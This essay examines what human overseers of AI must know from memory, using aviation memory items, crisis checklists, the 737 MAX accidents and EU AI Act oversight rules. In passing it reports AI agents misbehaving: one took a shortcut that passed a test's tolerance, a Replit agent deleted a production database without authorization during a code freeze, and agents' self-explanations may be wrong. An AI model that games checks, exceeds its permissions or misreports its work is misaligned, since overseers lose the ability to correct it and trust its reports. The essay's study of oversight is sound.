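# Which Knowledge Human Overseers of AI Must Hold in Their Heads Rather Than Look Up

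## What is the difference between knowing something and being able to look it up?

In human oversight of AI, a person called an overseer is responsible for checking an AI system's work or behaviour and can correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system's operation and output, and of intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

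Overseers can find most of what they need by consulting manuals, logs, search engines, colleagues and, increasingly, other AI systems. But some knowledge is useful only if they already have it when they need it. What they must already know depends a good deal on the kind of oversight they do.

### Who the overseers are

Some overseers review single outputs, like a doctor who reads an AI-drafted scan report before it enters the patient's file. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave this job to people trained in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two test exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They could consult a sample solution on paper throughout, but many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they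 wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

Others monitor agents, which are AI systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. The obvious difficulty is the amount of material to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) describes a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had 7,230 words to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the monitor is often also the user who set the task, and a user who has to approve one step after another tends to stop reading what they approve.

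Incident responders start work after something has broken. They have to work out what happened, limit the damage and get the system running again, usually while customers wait.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses three labels common in the field: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Reviewers fit the first label and monitors the second fairly well, but incident responders fit none of the three. People over the loop, such as a developer who checks a model for slow decline over several weeks, can generally stop and read, so what they know from memory matters less.

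### The basic terms

Internalized knowledge is knowledge a person can use at once, without consulting a document, a tool or another person. It includes both recall and recognition. Recall is producing something from memory, as when an engineer types the command that shuts down a server without checking it first. Recognition is seeing that a situation is of a known kind, as when a nurse sees a grey, sweating patient and thinks of a heart attack before any test results are back. Someone may easily recognise a thing they can't recall, such as an answer they can pick out on a multiple-choice test but couldn't write on a blank page.

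A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does, what it depends on and how it fails. An engineer with a good one expects the checkout page to break when the login service goes down, although nothing on the page mentions logins.

Two biases can distort an overseer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a radiologist might pass a scan as clear because the software marked nothing on it. Anchoring is the tendency to judge something too close to a value or answer seen beforehand. A teacher who has seen the AI give an essay a seven might give it a six, when she would otherwise have given it a four.

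A check is independent if its errors do not come from the same source as the errors it is meant to catch. An overseer can independently check a chatbot's citation by searching a library catalogue for the paper, but not by asking the same chatbot.

### The case for looking things up

For most facts, looking them up is better than relying on memory. A document does not fade, and when someone corrects it, everyone who opens it afterwards sees the correction. An engineer may remember a system's settings exactly as they were in spring and still be wrong, because a colleague changed them in June. Looking facts up also frees effort that the overseer can use for judgement.

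There are also facts that even an expert cannot settle from memory. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether a paper cited in a bibliography exists. An entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the paper is real. An expert may find the entry suspicious, but only a search can settle the question. Such searches are worth making because Li and colleagues report that, in early 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that does not exist.

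Anyone who wants overseers to memorise something should have to show why, because each item takes training time and can go out of date without the overseer noticing.

### When lookup fails

Looking something up fails when there is no time for it, when the person does not know that anything needs looking up, or when the source is unavailable or is the AI being checked.

Lack of time is the most familiar of these, and it is why airlines have pilots memorize a few emergency steps. AI agents create time pressure because they work fast and can take actions that nobody can undo. Passi and Singh note that a small early error, such as a misread file, can compound while the agent runs until it becomes expensive or irreversible. But an overseer who knows how to pause the agent can often do that and then read the manual, so memorizing how to pause it may make it unnecessary to memorize many other things.

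It is harder to guard against not knowing that there is anything to look up, because the overseer gets no sign of it. Passi and Singh found an example in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and counted as correct. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Everyone in the laboratory knew the right method, but nothing in the output file gave them a reason to ask about it. They found the shortcut only when they went back over how the agent had reached its figures.

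The same thing can happen when the missing fact is public. Li and colleagues recount that the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. A reader could have found it by comparing the quotation with the judgment, but would first have had to doubt the quotation.

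The last condition covers two situations. In the first, the source is out of reach, as when the fault that takes down a service also takes down the internal website with the repair instructions. In the second, the source is quick to consult but is not independent. Li and colleagues prove a limit on monitors that read only an AI system's internal record. If two runs leave exactly the same record but the system departed from its goal in only one of them, such a monitor must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The proof rules out certainty on every possible run, but a system's own record could still be good evidence most of the time. Passi and Singh are more sceptical on practical grounds. They regard asking an agent to explain its actions as a poor substitute for an audit, because its explanations can be incomplete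 or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### An engineer on call

The conditions can occur together, as in this invented case. An engineer is on call overnight for an online shop's payment service, so alarms about the service go to them. A coding agent can change the live service's settings, restart its programs and alter its database. Staff can also ask a chat assistant questions about the company's systems. The agent and the assistant use the same AI model.

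Suppose an engineer gets an alert at three in the morning that payments are failing. By the time the engineer has opened a laptop, an AI agent has named a cause, written a fix, prepared a change to a database table, and summarized it all fluently and confidently. The change will go through in about two minutes unless the engineer stops it. The engineer wants to know whether anyone can reverse the change, what else uses that table, and how to cut off the agent's access. Some of this is in the company's runbook, a written procedure for handling a known kind of fault, but the runbook is on an internal page that is slow to load. So the engineer asks the agent, which replies that the change is safe.

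The reply may well be right. But if the model has a systematic error about tables like this one, the agent and the assistant can both repeat it, and their agreement will look like a second opinion while adding very little. Also, if the refund system reads the same table, an engineer who doesn't already know this will have no reason to ask about refunds.

Li and colleagues cite an incident that makes this case more plausible. A coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, the one that a live service runs on, without authorization and during a code freeze, when changes to the software are supposed to stop.

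### What the law asks

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has two articles on the people who oversee high-risk systems. These systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Whether the coding agent in the scenario counted as high-risk would depend on what the service did.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to supply them in a form that lets overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support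 them.

Neither article specifies what an overseer must know without looking it up. A regulator might read "competence" as excluding someone who needs the manual for every answer, but the wording does not require this.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act names automation bias but no other cognitive bias, such as anchoring. They also find that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although deployers control the workload, training and working conditions that help cause it. They see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet this duty by just issuing a notice. Even awareness of the bias would do little for the engineer on call, who may know that people over-trust machines and still not know whether anyone can restore the table.

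Proving compliance will not be simple either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes effective human oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

As of December 2026, neither article applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed both. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording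 of either article, but it softened a more general duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

### What overseers need

Researchers have described what oversight requires in more detail than the legislators have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the seminar's starting point, which was that an effective overseer has epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), causal power (the means to change it), self-control and fitting intentions.

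Gaube and colleagues then set out preconditions for monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant signs are available in time and that the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires an overseer who has the authority, skill and willingness to act and who understands the situation correctly. It also requires an available action that addresses the risk and does not take too long. For the engineer on call, the pending database change must appear in the logs, and the engineer must spot it among everything else and see what it threatens. The engineer then needs permission to stop the agent, the skill to do so, and a stop mechanism that works within two minutes.

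A company can build the logs and the stop mechanism and grant the permission, but detecting and interpreting depend much more on what the overseer already knows. Gaube and colleagues do not make this distinction. They list training and documentation together as aids to interpretation, and do not distinguish an overseer who has learnt a warning sign from one who could read about it. The difference hardly matters for a senior radiologist auditing last month's reports, but it may decide the outcome for the engineer.

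The framework synthesizes earlier research, and the evidence for it is modest. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a planning template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template helps people plan, but nobody measured whether it helped overseers catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it, a dilemma they cannot resolve. They concede that real-time human oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that protection may have to come from limits developers build in before deployment.

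## Which actions are too urgent to look up?

An action is too urgent to look up when the search would take longer than the emergency allows. Airlines have had pilots memorise such actions for decades, while hospitals have been giving crisis teams more to read. Evidence supports both approaches, and most of it is consistent once the first steps of a response are considered separately from the rest.

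### The time test

Looking something up is safe only if four stretches of time add up to less than the time that passes before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to find + time to read + time to act < time to irreversible harm

The available time runs from the start of the fault, so a late alarm leaves less time for the later stages. The time spent acting includes the wait for the action to take effect. A person who works from memory doesn't have to find and read the instructions, and needs only a moment to recall the step.

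The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. In a fast emergency, an airliner loses cabin pressure at high altitude, and the pilots have 40 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they become too confused to do it. In a slow emergency, a generator fails, and the aircraft can run on its other power sources for half an hour.

| | Pressure loss, using the handbook | Pressure loss, from memory | Generator failure, using the handbook |
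|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 5 s | 30 s |
| Find the page | 20 s | none | 60 s |
| Read or recall | 10 s | 2 s | 60 s |
| Act | 10 s | 10 s | 120 s |
| Total | 45 s | 17 s | 270 s |
| Time to irreversible harm | 40 s | 40 s | 1,800 s |

Pilots who lose pressure are five seconds too late if they use the handbook, but have 23 seconds to spare if they act from memory. Memorising the generator procedure would gain nothing, because the crew has 25 minutes to spare and the written procedure is more reliable than their memory. If the pressure loss left only ten seconds, even acting from memory would be too slow, and only an automatic system could protect them.

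Putting on the mask also gives the pilots time to open the handbook for the remaining steps, because the 40-second limit no longer applies once they have oxygen.

The same calculation applies to the engineer on call, who had about two minutes before the agent's database change went through. If reading the alert takes 30 seconds and the runbook page takes 90 seconds to load, the two minutes run out before the engineer can start reading the runbook. Stopping the agent with a remembered command might take 15 seconds.

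The test should not use average search times, because searches sometimes go badly wrong. *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian's NASA study of how crews actually use these documents, gives several cases. In 1980 the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook. It was in the "Emergency" section, and all 301 people on board died. On United flight 811 in 1989, an explosive loss of pressure sucked the flight engineer's checklists out of the cockpit and scattered them over the first-class cabin.

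Memorising a procedure may not help if the procedure itself is too long. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an odd smell. Even pilots who knew the checklists by heart would probably not have finished in time. Burian suggests adding points to such checklists at which the crew gives up on the procedure and concentrates on landing.

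### Memory items

In aviation, a memory item is an emergency step that pilots must perform before they open the checklist. *Checklist Memory Items* (Maltby, 2013) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1995 definition, which covers an action that a pilot must take "so quickly that reference to a checklist is not practical". The urgency must come from a possible loss of control, an incapacitated crew member, or damage to the aircraft that would make continued safe flight improbable.

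So a fault has to be both serious and fast to justify a memorized response, and airlines have not always followed that rule. *Checklist vs. memory items* (Air Facts, 2021), an opinion piece, objects to training that puts a generator failure in the same class as an impending stall, in which the wing is about to stop producing enough lift. A pilot has to respond to a stall warning at once, by easing the load on the wing and adding power. The piece argues that this response should be instinctive, and that drilling slower faults the same way makes it harder for the response to become so.

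The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (CAP 676, 2006) also limited how many steps pilots had to remember. It told designers to restrict these memory items to the actions needed to stabilise the situation, because recall is poor under stress. It recommended fewer than four steps and allowed at most six where there was more than one pilot. A pilot flying alone might need more. The memorised steps still appeared at the top of the written checklist so that the crew could confirm them afterwards. The Authority withdrew the guidance on 20 November 2026.

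If a pilot has a 95 per cent chance of recalling each step correctly, and a slip on one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of getting every step right is 86 per cent for three steps, 74 per cent for six and 54 per cent for twelve. Real slips are not independent, since one step often prompts the next, but long sequences are still riskier than short ones.

American practice has been much looser than the British advice. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) compared 11 sets of checklists from seven North American airlines and found that the number of memory items in a set ranged from 1 to 87. For a cabin-pressure warning on the same generation of Boeing 737, one airline required three steps from memory and another ten. At least one of the two probably hadn't asked which steps could not wait.

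About 12 per cent of the 239 items that Burian classified were conditions, timings or notes rather than simple actions. One instruction, for example, applied only if two things were true at once. Pilots had to remember these items and also judge whether they applied, which is a lot to ask in the first seconds of an emergency.

### What pilots remember when nobody has warned them

Airlines test pilots on memory items regularly, but the pilots know the test is coming and study for it. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* (Au, 2005) reports an unannounced test. Sixteen Boeing 737 pilots at a major US airline volunteered at their crew base, on their way to or from a flight. Au told them the research was about the aircraft's alerting system. One guessed the real purpose, so the analysis covers the other 15. They averaged more than 13,000 flying hours and six months since their last proficiency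 check.

Each pilot sat alone in front of a poster of the flight deck and talked through five emergencies: an engine start that had to be abandoned, a surging engine, a rapid loss of cabin pressure, the failure of both engines, and a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail surface that helps set the aircraft's pitch keeps moving when it should not. Au described normal flight and then the signs of the fault. The pilots had their airline's handbook and could choose whichever checklist they thought was right.

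The pilots made 23 errors in choosing the checklist, and Au attributes 20 of these to focusing on a single cue. When the oil pressure light stayed on during the engine start, for example, four pilots turned to the checklist for low oil pressure. Two of them realised their mistake when the steps made no sense for an aircraft on the ground. Another pilot kept reading a checklist meant for flight, skipping the steps that did not apply, until he reached the one that shut the engine down. The surging engine was even harder to identify. Only two pilots found the right checklist, one of them after Au accidentally said the word "surging". Pilots who noticed the banging noises mostly thought of a fire or severe damage, and those who noticed the temperature thought of overheating.

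The pilots also added steps of their own, mostly in the double engine failure, where some said they would do whatever it took to get an engine running. Two would have waited three seconds before trying to restart, a habit from military flying. Some were willing to let the engines overheat, which could have turned a temporary loss of power in heavy rain into real damage. But a few additions may have been sensible. Four pilots tried to stop the runaway stabiliser with the electric trim switches, and one of them said this had worked when it happened to him.

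This study is small, and it probably makes pilots look worse than they are in one respect. None of the five faults had its own warning light, so the pilots had to work out each one from scattered signs, which Au calls an uncommon task. They also had no second pilot to correct them. But they were under no stress, and Au expects at least as many errors in a real emergency. Au gives no overall rate for forgotten steps, so the study can't show how reliable memory items are in general. It does show that experienced pilots can go wrong before they recall anything, even with the handbook in their hands.

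Pilots probably remember a good deal of what they know because they practice it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, examined 75 memory failures that airline pilots had reported voluntarily in 2001. The crew recalled the wrong information in only one case. In the other 74, they forgot to do something they had meant to do, such as calling the control tower before landing. Nowinski and colleagues think pilots rarely fail to retrieve what they use all the time. Memory items are different, because pilots may go months without thinking about them.

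A crew can still do a lot from memory. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and the crew landed it 13 minutes later. According to Burian, they completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. They opened the book once, to find the right speed for landing with reduced flaps. They were right to look that up, since people tend to misremember numbers for unusual situations.

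### When reading is faster

Working from memory can lose time rather than save it if the person forgets an important step. Au cites an earlier United Airlines study of the emergency descent, in which pilots quickly bring an aircraft down to air that people can breathe. Crews who worked from memory sometimes forgot the speedbrake, panels on the wings that add drag so the aircraft can descend faster. Crews who read the checklist took longer to get through the steps but remembered the speedbrake and reached a safe altitude sooner.

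In a made-up example, the steps take 10 seconds from memory and 25 seconds from a list, and the descent takes four minutes with the speedbrake and six without. Reading the list adds 15 seconds every time, and forgetting the speedbrake adds 120. Reading is faster on average if crews working from memory forget the speedbrake more than one time in eight. If the aim is to avoid the worst case, a smaller risk of forgetting would justify the list.

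The comparison needs some caution because Au gives no figures and says only that crews occasionally forgot the speedbrake. It was also United's own validation study of a "quick reference checklist", a short list made for speed, so it does not show that a crew would do as well searching a thick handbook.

These short lists have changed what pilots need to memorise. Burian writes that airlines began using them in the mid-to-late 1990s, usually as a separate card or on the cover of the handbook. Each list gathers the urgent steps for every emergency. In the invented pressure-loss case, a card that took three seconds to find and five to read would cut the total to 23 seconds, well inside the limit. During Burian's study, one airline introduced a card for its Boeing 737s and reduced its memory items from 70 to 30. Its pilots no longer had to memorise the ten steps for a runaway stabiliser.

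In AOPA's *What to memorize?*, the airline pilot Chip Wright reports that some airlines and corporate flight departments have dropped memorised procedures altogether in favour of a card. Wright still thinks pilots of small aircraft should know the best gliding speed "cold", because an engine failure at low altitude leaves no time to look it up. With most other faults, the pilot has enough time as long as the engine is running.

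A card helps only if it is within reach, and a pilot who stalls close to the ground has no time to read one. But an organisation that wants people to memorise a procedure should first check whether it could make the procedure quicker to find.

### Checklists in medical emergencies

The best evidence for reading instructions in a crisis comes from surgery. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes a randomised trial at an academic medical centre and two community hospitals. In the trial, 17 operating-room teams went through 106 simulated crises, such as severe allergic reactions, air in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest. Each team used crisis checklists for half of its scenarios and worked from memory for the other half. The teams missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them, and every team did better with the checklists.

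This is a large effect, and because each team worked both with and without the lists, differences in skill between teams can't explain it. But the researchers counted missed steps, and a team could complete every step and still start slowly. They also ran the trial in a simulator, so it didn't directly measure how many patients would live.

Smaller teams may benefit too. In *The use of a cognitive aid app supports guideline-conforming cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, Grundgeiger, Hahn and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned pairs of one emergency physician and one nurse to handle a simulated cardiac arrest with or without a tablet app that prompted them on the timing and coordination of treatment. Pairs with the app followed the guidelines more closely.

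The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025), a summary of its current guidelines, recommends cognitive aids for healthcare professionals during a resuscitation but not for lay rescuers. A cognitive aid is anything that prompts people on what to do, such as a checklist, card or app. *Part 12*, the guidelines' chapter on training, covers these aids and incorporates evidence reviews by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation.

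A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions immediately, and a bystander who is reading a screen may not have started them. Simulations provide some evidence that aids delay bystanders, but the cause is uncertain. *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response* reports a simulation in which lay responders who used an emergency app called MySOS took longer to begin cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), though the quality of their CPR was not significantly different. The researchers suspect that using the app took up time and attention, but they did not measure mental workload and call this a hypothesis. They also cite a review in which some studies of lay rescuers found worse performance with an aid.

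### Dividing the work between memory and a list

These results seem to conflict because the tasks differ. The surgical teams had many steps to complete, and missing one was a bigger danger than taking a few seconds to read it, so a list suited them. The bystander is better served by memory because almost everything depends on starting one simple action.

In most professional emergencies, the first steps are few and urgent, and taking them often gives people more time. Later steps are more numerous and depend on details, but by then there is usually time to read. *CPADS-30* proposes this division for cardiac arrest. It is a memory aid for the doctor leading the response, covers only the first 30 seconds, and begins with assigning someone to chest compressions. The team then follows the full written procedure. Four specialists devised the aid by consensus, and its effects on treatment speed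 and survival have not yet been tested.

The need to memorize also depends on how many people are present. One member of a surgical team can read aloud while the others work, and one airline pilot can fly while the other goes through the checklist, but someone alone has to stop one task to do the other. This would explain why CAP 676 allowed single pilots more memory items, and it may partly explain why aids work better for medical teams than for bystanders. An AI overseer working alone at night is in the single pilot's position and may need to remember more than a colleague on a staffed incident team.

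Maltby lists five criticisms of memory items. They depend on the crew identifying the problem correctly. A crew that picks the wrong checklist will take the wrong actions. Acting at once leaves no time for analysis, so the crew may make things worse or solve the wrong problem. Concentrating on the steps draws attention away from everything else. Finally, people forget things. Maltby wrote the review as an intern at the European Aviation Safety Agency, which published it without adopting or endorsing its views. Danish investigators had prompted the work after a serious incident at Copenhagen in 2011 because they believed the number of memory items was growing. Maltby found little evidence of this, but also little research on memory items.

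The first two criticisms apply almost as well to written checklists, since Au's pilots chose the wrong ones with the handbook in front of them. The third is the most useful because it suggests how to choose what people memorise. Crews will sometimes act on a wrong diagnosis, so the best memory items are those that do little harm when the diagnosis is wrong. Putting on an oxygen mask unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, whereas shutting down the wrong engine may lose the aircraft. Some airlines guard against this by slowing down the riskier steps. In Burian's sample, 24 memory items required both pilots to confirm that they had the right lever, handle or switch before anyone moved it.

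Pausing an AI agent is often a good memory item by this standard, because the command is short and the overseer can use it without knowing what has gone wrong. Other urgent steps, such as the response to a runaway stabiliser, help only if the person has recognised the fault. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had to recognise the problem while also dealing with several other warnings.

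## What must overseers know to notice that something is wrong?

An overseer who has memorised the command for pausing an agent must still recognise when to use it. Manuals don't solve this problem, because people open one only when they already suspect that something is wrong. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after its crew failed to notice that it had slowed to an unsafe speed on approach. *Vigilance impossible* cites this as one of several accidents that happened even though airlines had formally assigned one pilot to keep watch. Passi and Singh similarly say that a pause button does not help users of AI agents who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

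Overseers also need to suspect the right problem. Au's pilots knew they had a fault and still turned to the wrong checklist. What people notice depends heavily on what they expect to see, which depends on what they know about the system.

### How automation surprises arise

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. According to De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), this usually occurs when the system acts without having just received a command, the operator's mental model of the system has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

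A pilot in the survey gave an everyday example. If the crew programs a new approach while the aircraft is already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happens and was still surprised for a fraction of a second. A pilot who didn't know would have had to work it out while the aircraft was turning the wrong way.

### What pilots knew about their automation

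Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, measured the gaps in 20 airline pilots' mental models of the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a programmed route. The system has many modes, which differ in their targets and in how the system reaches them. It sometimes changes mode without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

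Fourteen of the pilots had flown the Boeing 737-300 for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours with this kind of automation. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods set routine tasks, introduced faults, and asked the pilots during quiet stretches what the system would do.

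The pilots handled the routine work well. Fewer than six had any difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse when a question required them to understand the system or predict its behaviour.

| What Sarter and Woods asked | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
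| Which mode indications will appear during the take-off run? | 5 named both of the main ones, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| How would you leave the automatic approach mode on final descent? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude |

The gap matters in the first question because the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, is still driving the throttles towards take-off power at 40 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Three of the 16 pilots remembered the missing step once Sarter and Woods asked about the autothrottle directly. One of the four who gave the right answer at once thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

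Sarter and Woods call knowledge that pilots can recite but not apply in flight "inert knowledge". For an overseer, inert knowledge is nearly as bad as ignorance, because nobody will be there to ask the question that would bring it to mind.

In another test, Sarter and Woods cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made the guidance symbols disappear from an instrument that the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly. Only about half knew that without the signal the aircraft would keep descending at the same rate. Its motion would therefore not have alerted them at first.

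Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look straight at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. A pilot also has to expect a symbol to be there to notice that it has gone. Telling people to watch the screen more closely may therefore achieve little.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups differed greatly on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods suggest that gaps in pilots' knowledge remain after years of flying because the situations that would expose them are rare, and when one does occur, weak feedback may prevent the pilot from learning what went wrong.

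These error rates don't describe an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods chose questions to probe weaknesses found in earlier research, and the pilots described how they would abandon a take-off rather than actually doing it. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt this, because a pilot who doesn't understand the autothrottle has no reason to expect the throttles to move.

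In *What's it doing now?*, a talk about Boeing's work on the problem, Mumaw (2000) said that pilots tended to learn a limited set of procedures but no framework for reasoning about the system. Their training taught them how to use a mode but too little about why it existed or when to choose it. Mumaw wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model. Boeing's proposed material would explain what each mode was for, how it worked, when to use it and how it could lead a crew into error, but Boeing had not yet tested whether the material improved pilots' performance. A company could use the same headings to describe an AI agent to its overseers.

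### Too much trust, or a system that is hard to read?

De Boer and Dekker think automation surprises come more from the whole system of people, machines and working conditions than from gaps in what individuals know, which would make training a less obvious remedy. They collected 200 questionnaires from airline pilots, recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The answers suggest that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. Nine in ten of the reported surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it.

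The survey compared two explanations. In the over-trust account, operators come to rely on automation, stop checking it and miss its errors. In the sensemaking account, people constantly fit what they see to what they expect, and are surprised when the two no longer match. De Boer and Dekker count gaps in knowledge as evidence for the sensemaking account because they think complicated systems and poor displays partly cause these gaps.

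De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if over-trust were the main cause, a surprise should reduce trust, and an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the problem. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said their trust had not changed, and only 9 per cent reported a large drop. Of those who said how the surprise came to light, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves. De Boer and Dekker conclude that sensemaking fits the data better than over-trust does.

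This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a survey can collect only the surprises that somebody noticed. A pilot who trusted the system too much to check it, without consequences, had nothing to report. Over-trust would therefore produce cases that the survey missed.

The pilots' own explanations don't settle the matter. In 63 per cent of cases they named a system malfunction as a cause. Certified aircraft systems rarely break, so De Boer and Dekker reasonably guess that the pilots misunderstood the system, but the pilots didn't say so. De Boer and Dekker also put over-trust at 12 per cent, which is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots ticked. Those 38 are 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems was cited at 19 per cent, apparently as a share of surprises, so the two causes were about equally common.

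Each account probably explains some surprises, and an organisation needs to know which kind it is dealing with. Reminders and spot checks may help an overseer who has stopped looking, but they won't help one who looks at every screen and still can't tell what the system is doing. The second overseer needs clearer displays, practice with ambiguous faults, and perhaps a simpler system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

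In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a false sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the stabiliser. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if its sensor still gave a high reading.

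Pilots already had a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and it would have stopped MCAS. It includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise the problem and use the procedure. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Neither of the crews that crashed carried out the runaway procedure when the stabiliser first moved.

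The Lion Air pilots also had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, found that neither the flight manuals nor the crew's training mentioned it.

Barshi, Degani and colleagues show in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* how MCAS could mislead a pilot. If a faulty autopilot pushes the nose down, pulling back on the control column triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the stabiliser. MCAS disabled that switch, so a pilot who had never heard of MCAS could not predict whether pulling back would stop the stabiliser.

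The Lion Air crew also did not know that extending the flaps would switch MCAS off, so they could not recognize this remedy when they found it by accident. After MCAS first pushed the nose down, the captain ordered the flaps partly out again, and MCAS stopped. When the flaps later came back in, it resumed. Barshi and colleagues write that the flight could have landed safely with the flaps out.

The captain countered MCAS 21 times and then handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been correcting the stabiliser. The first officer, who had been busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, did not correct it enough.

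The missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a different Lion Air crew had completed the previous flight with the same aircraft, fault and manuals. According to the NTSB, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches. When he turned them back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor off again and the crew finished the flight with manual trim. These pilots recognised the symptom without knowing the cause. They also knew that mechanics had just replaced the sensor, and FlightGlobal reports that KNKT said this "may have helped". The log did not record that the control column had shaken throughout the flight or that the crew had used the runaway procedure, so the next crew did not have this information.

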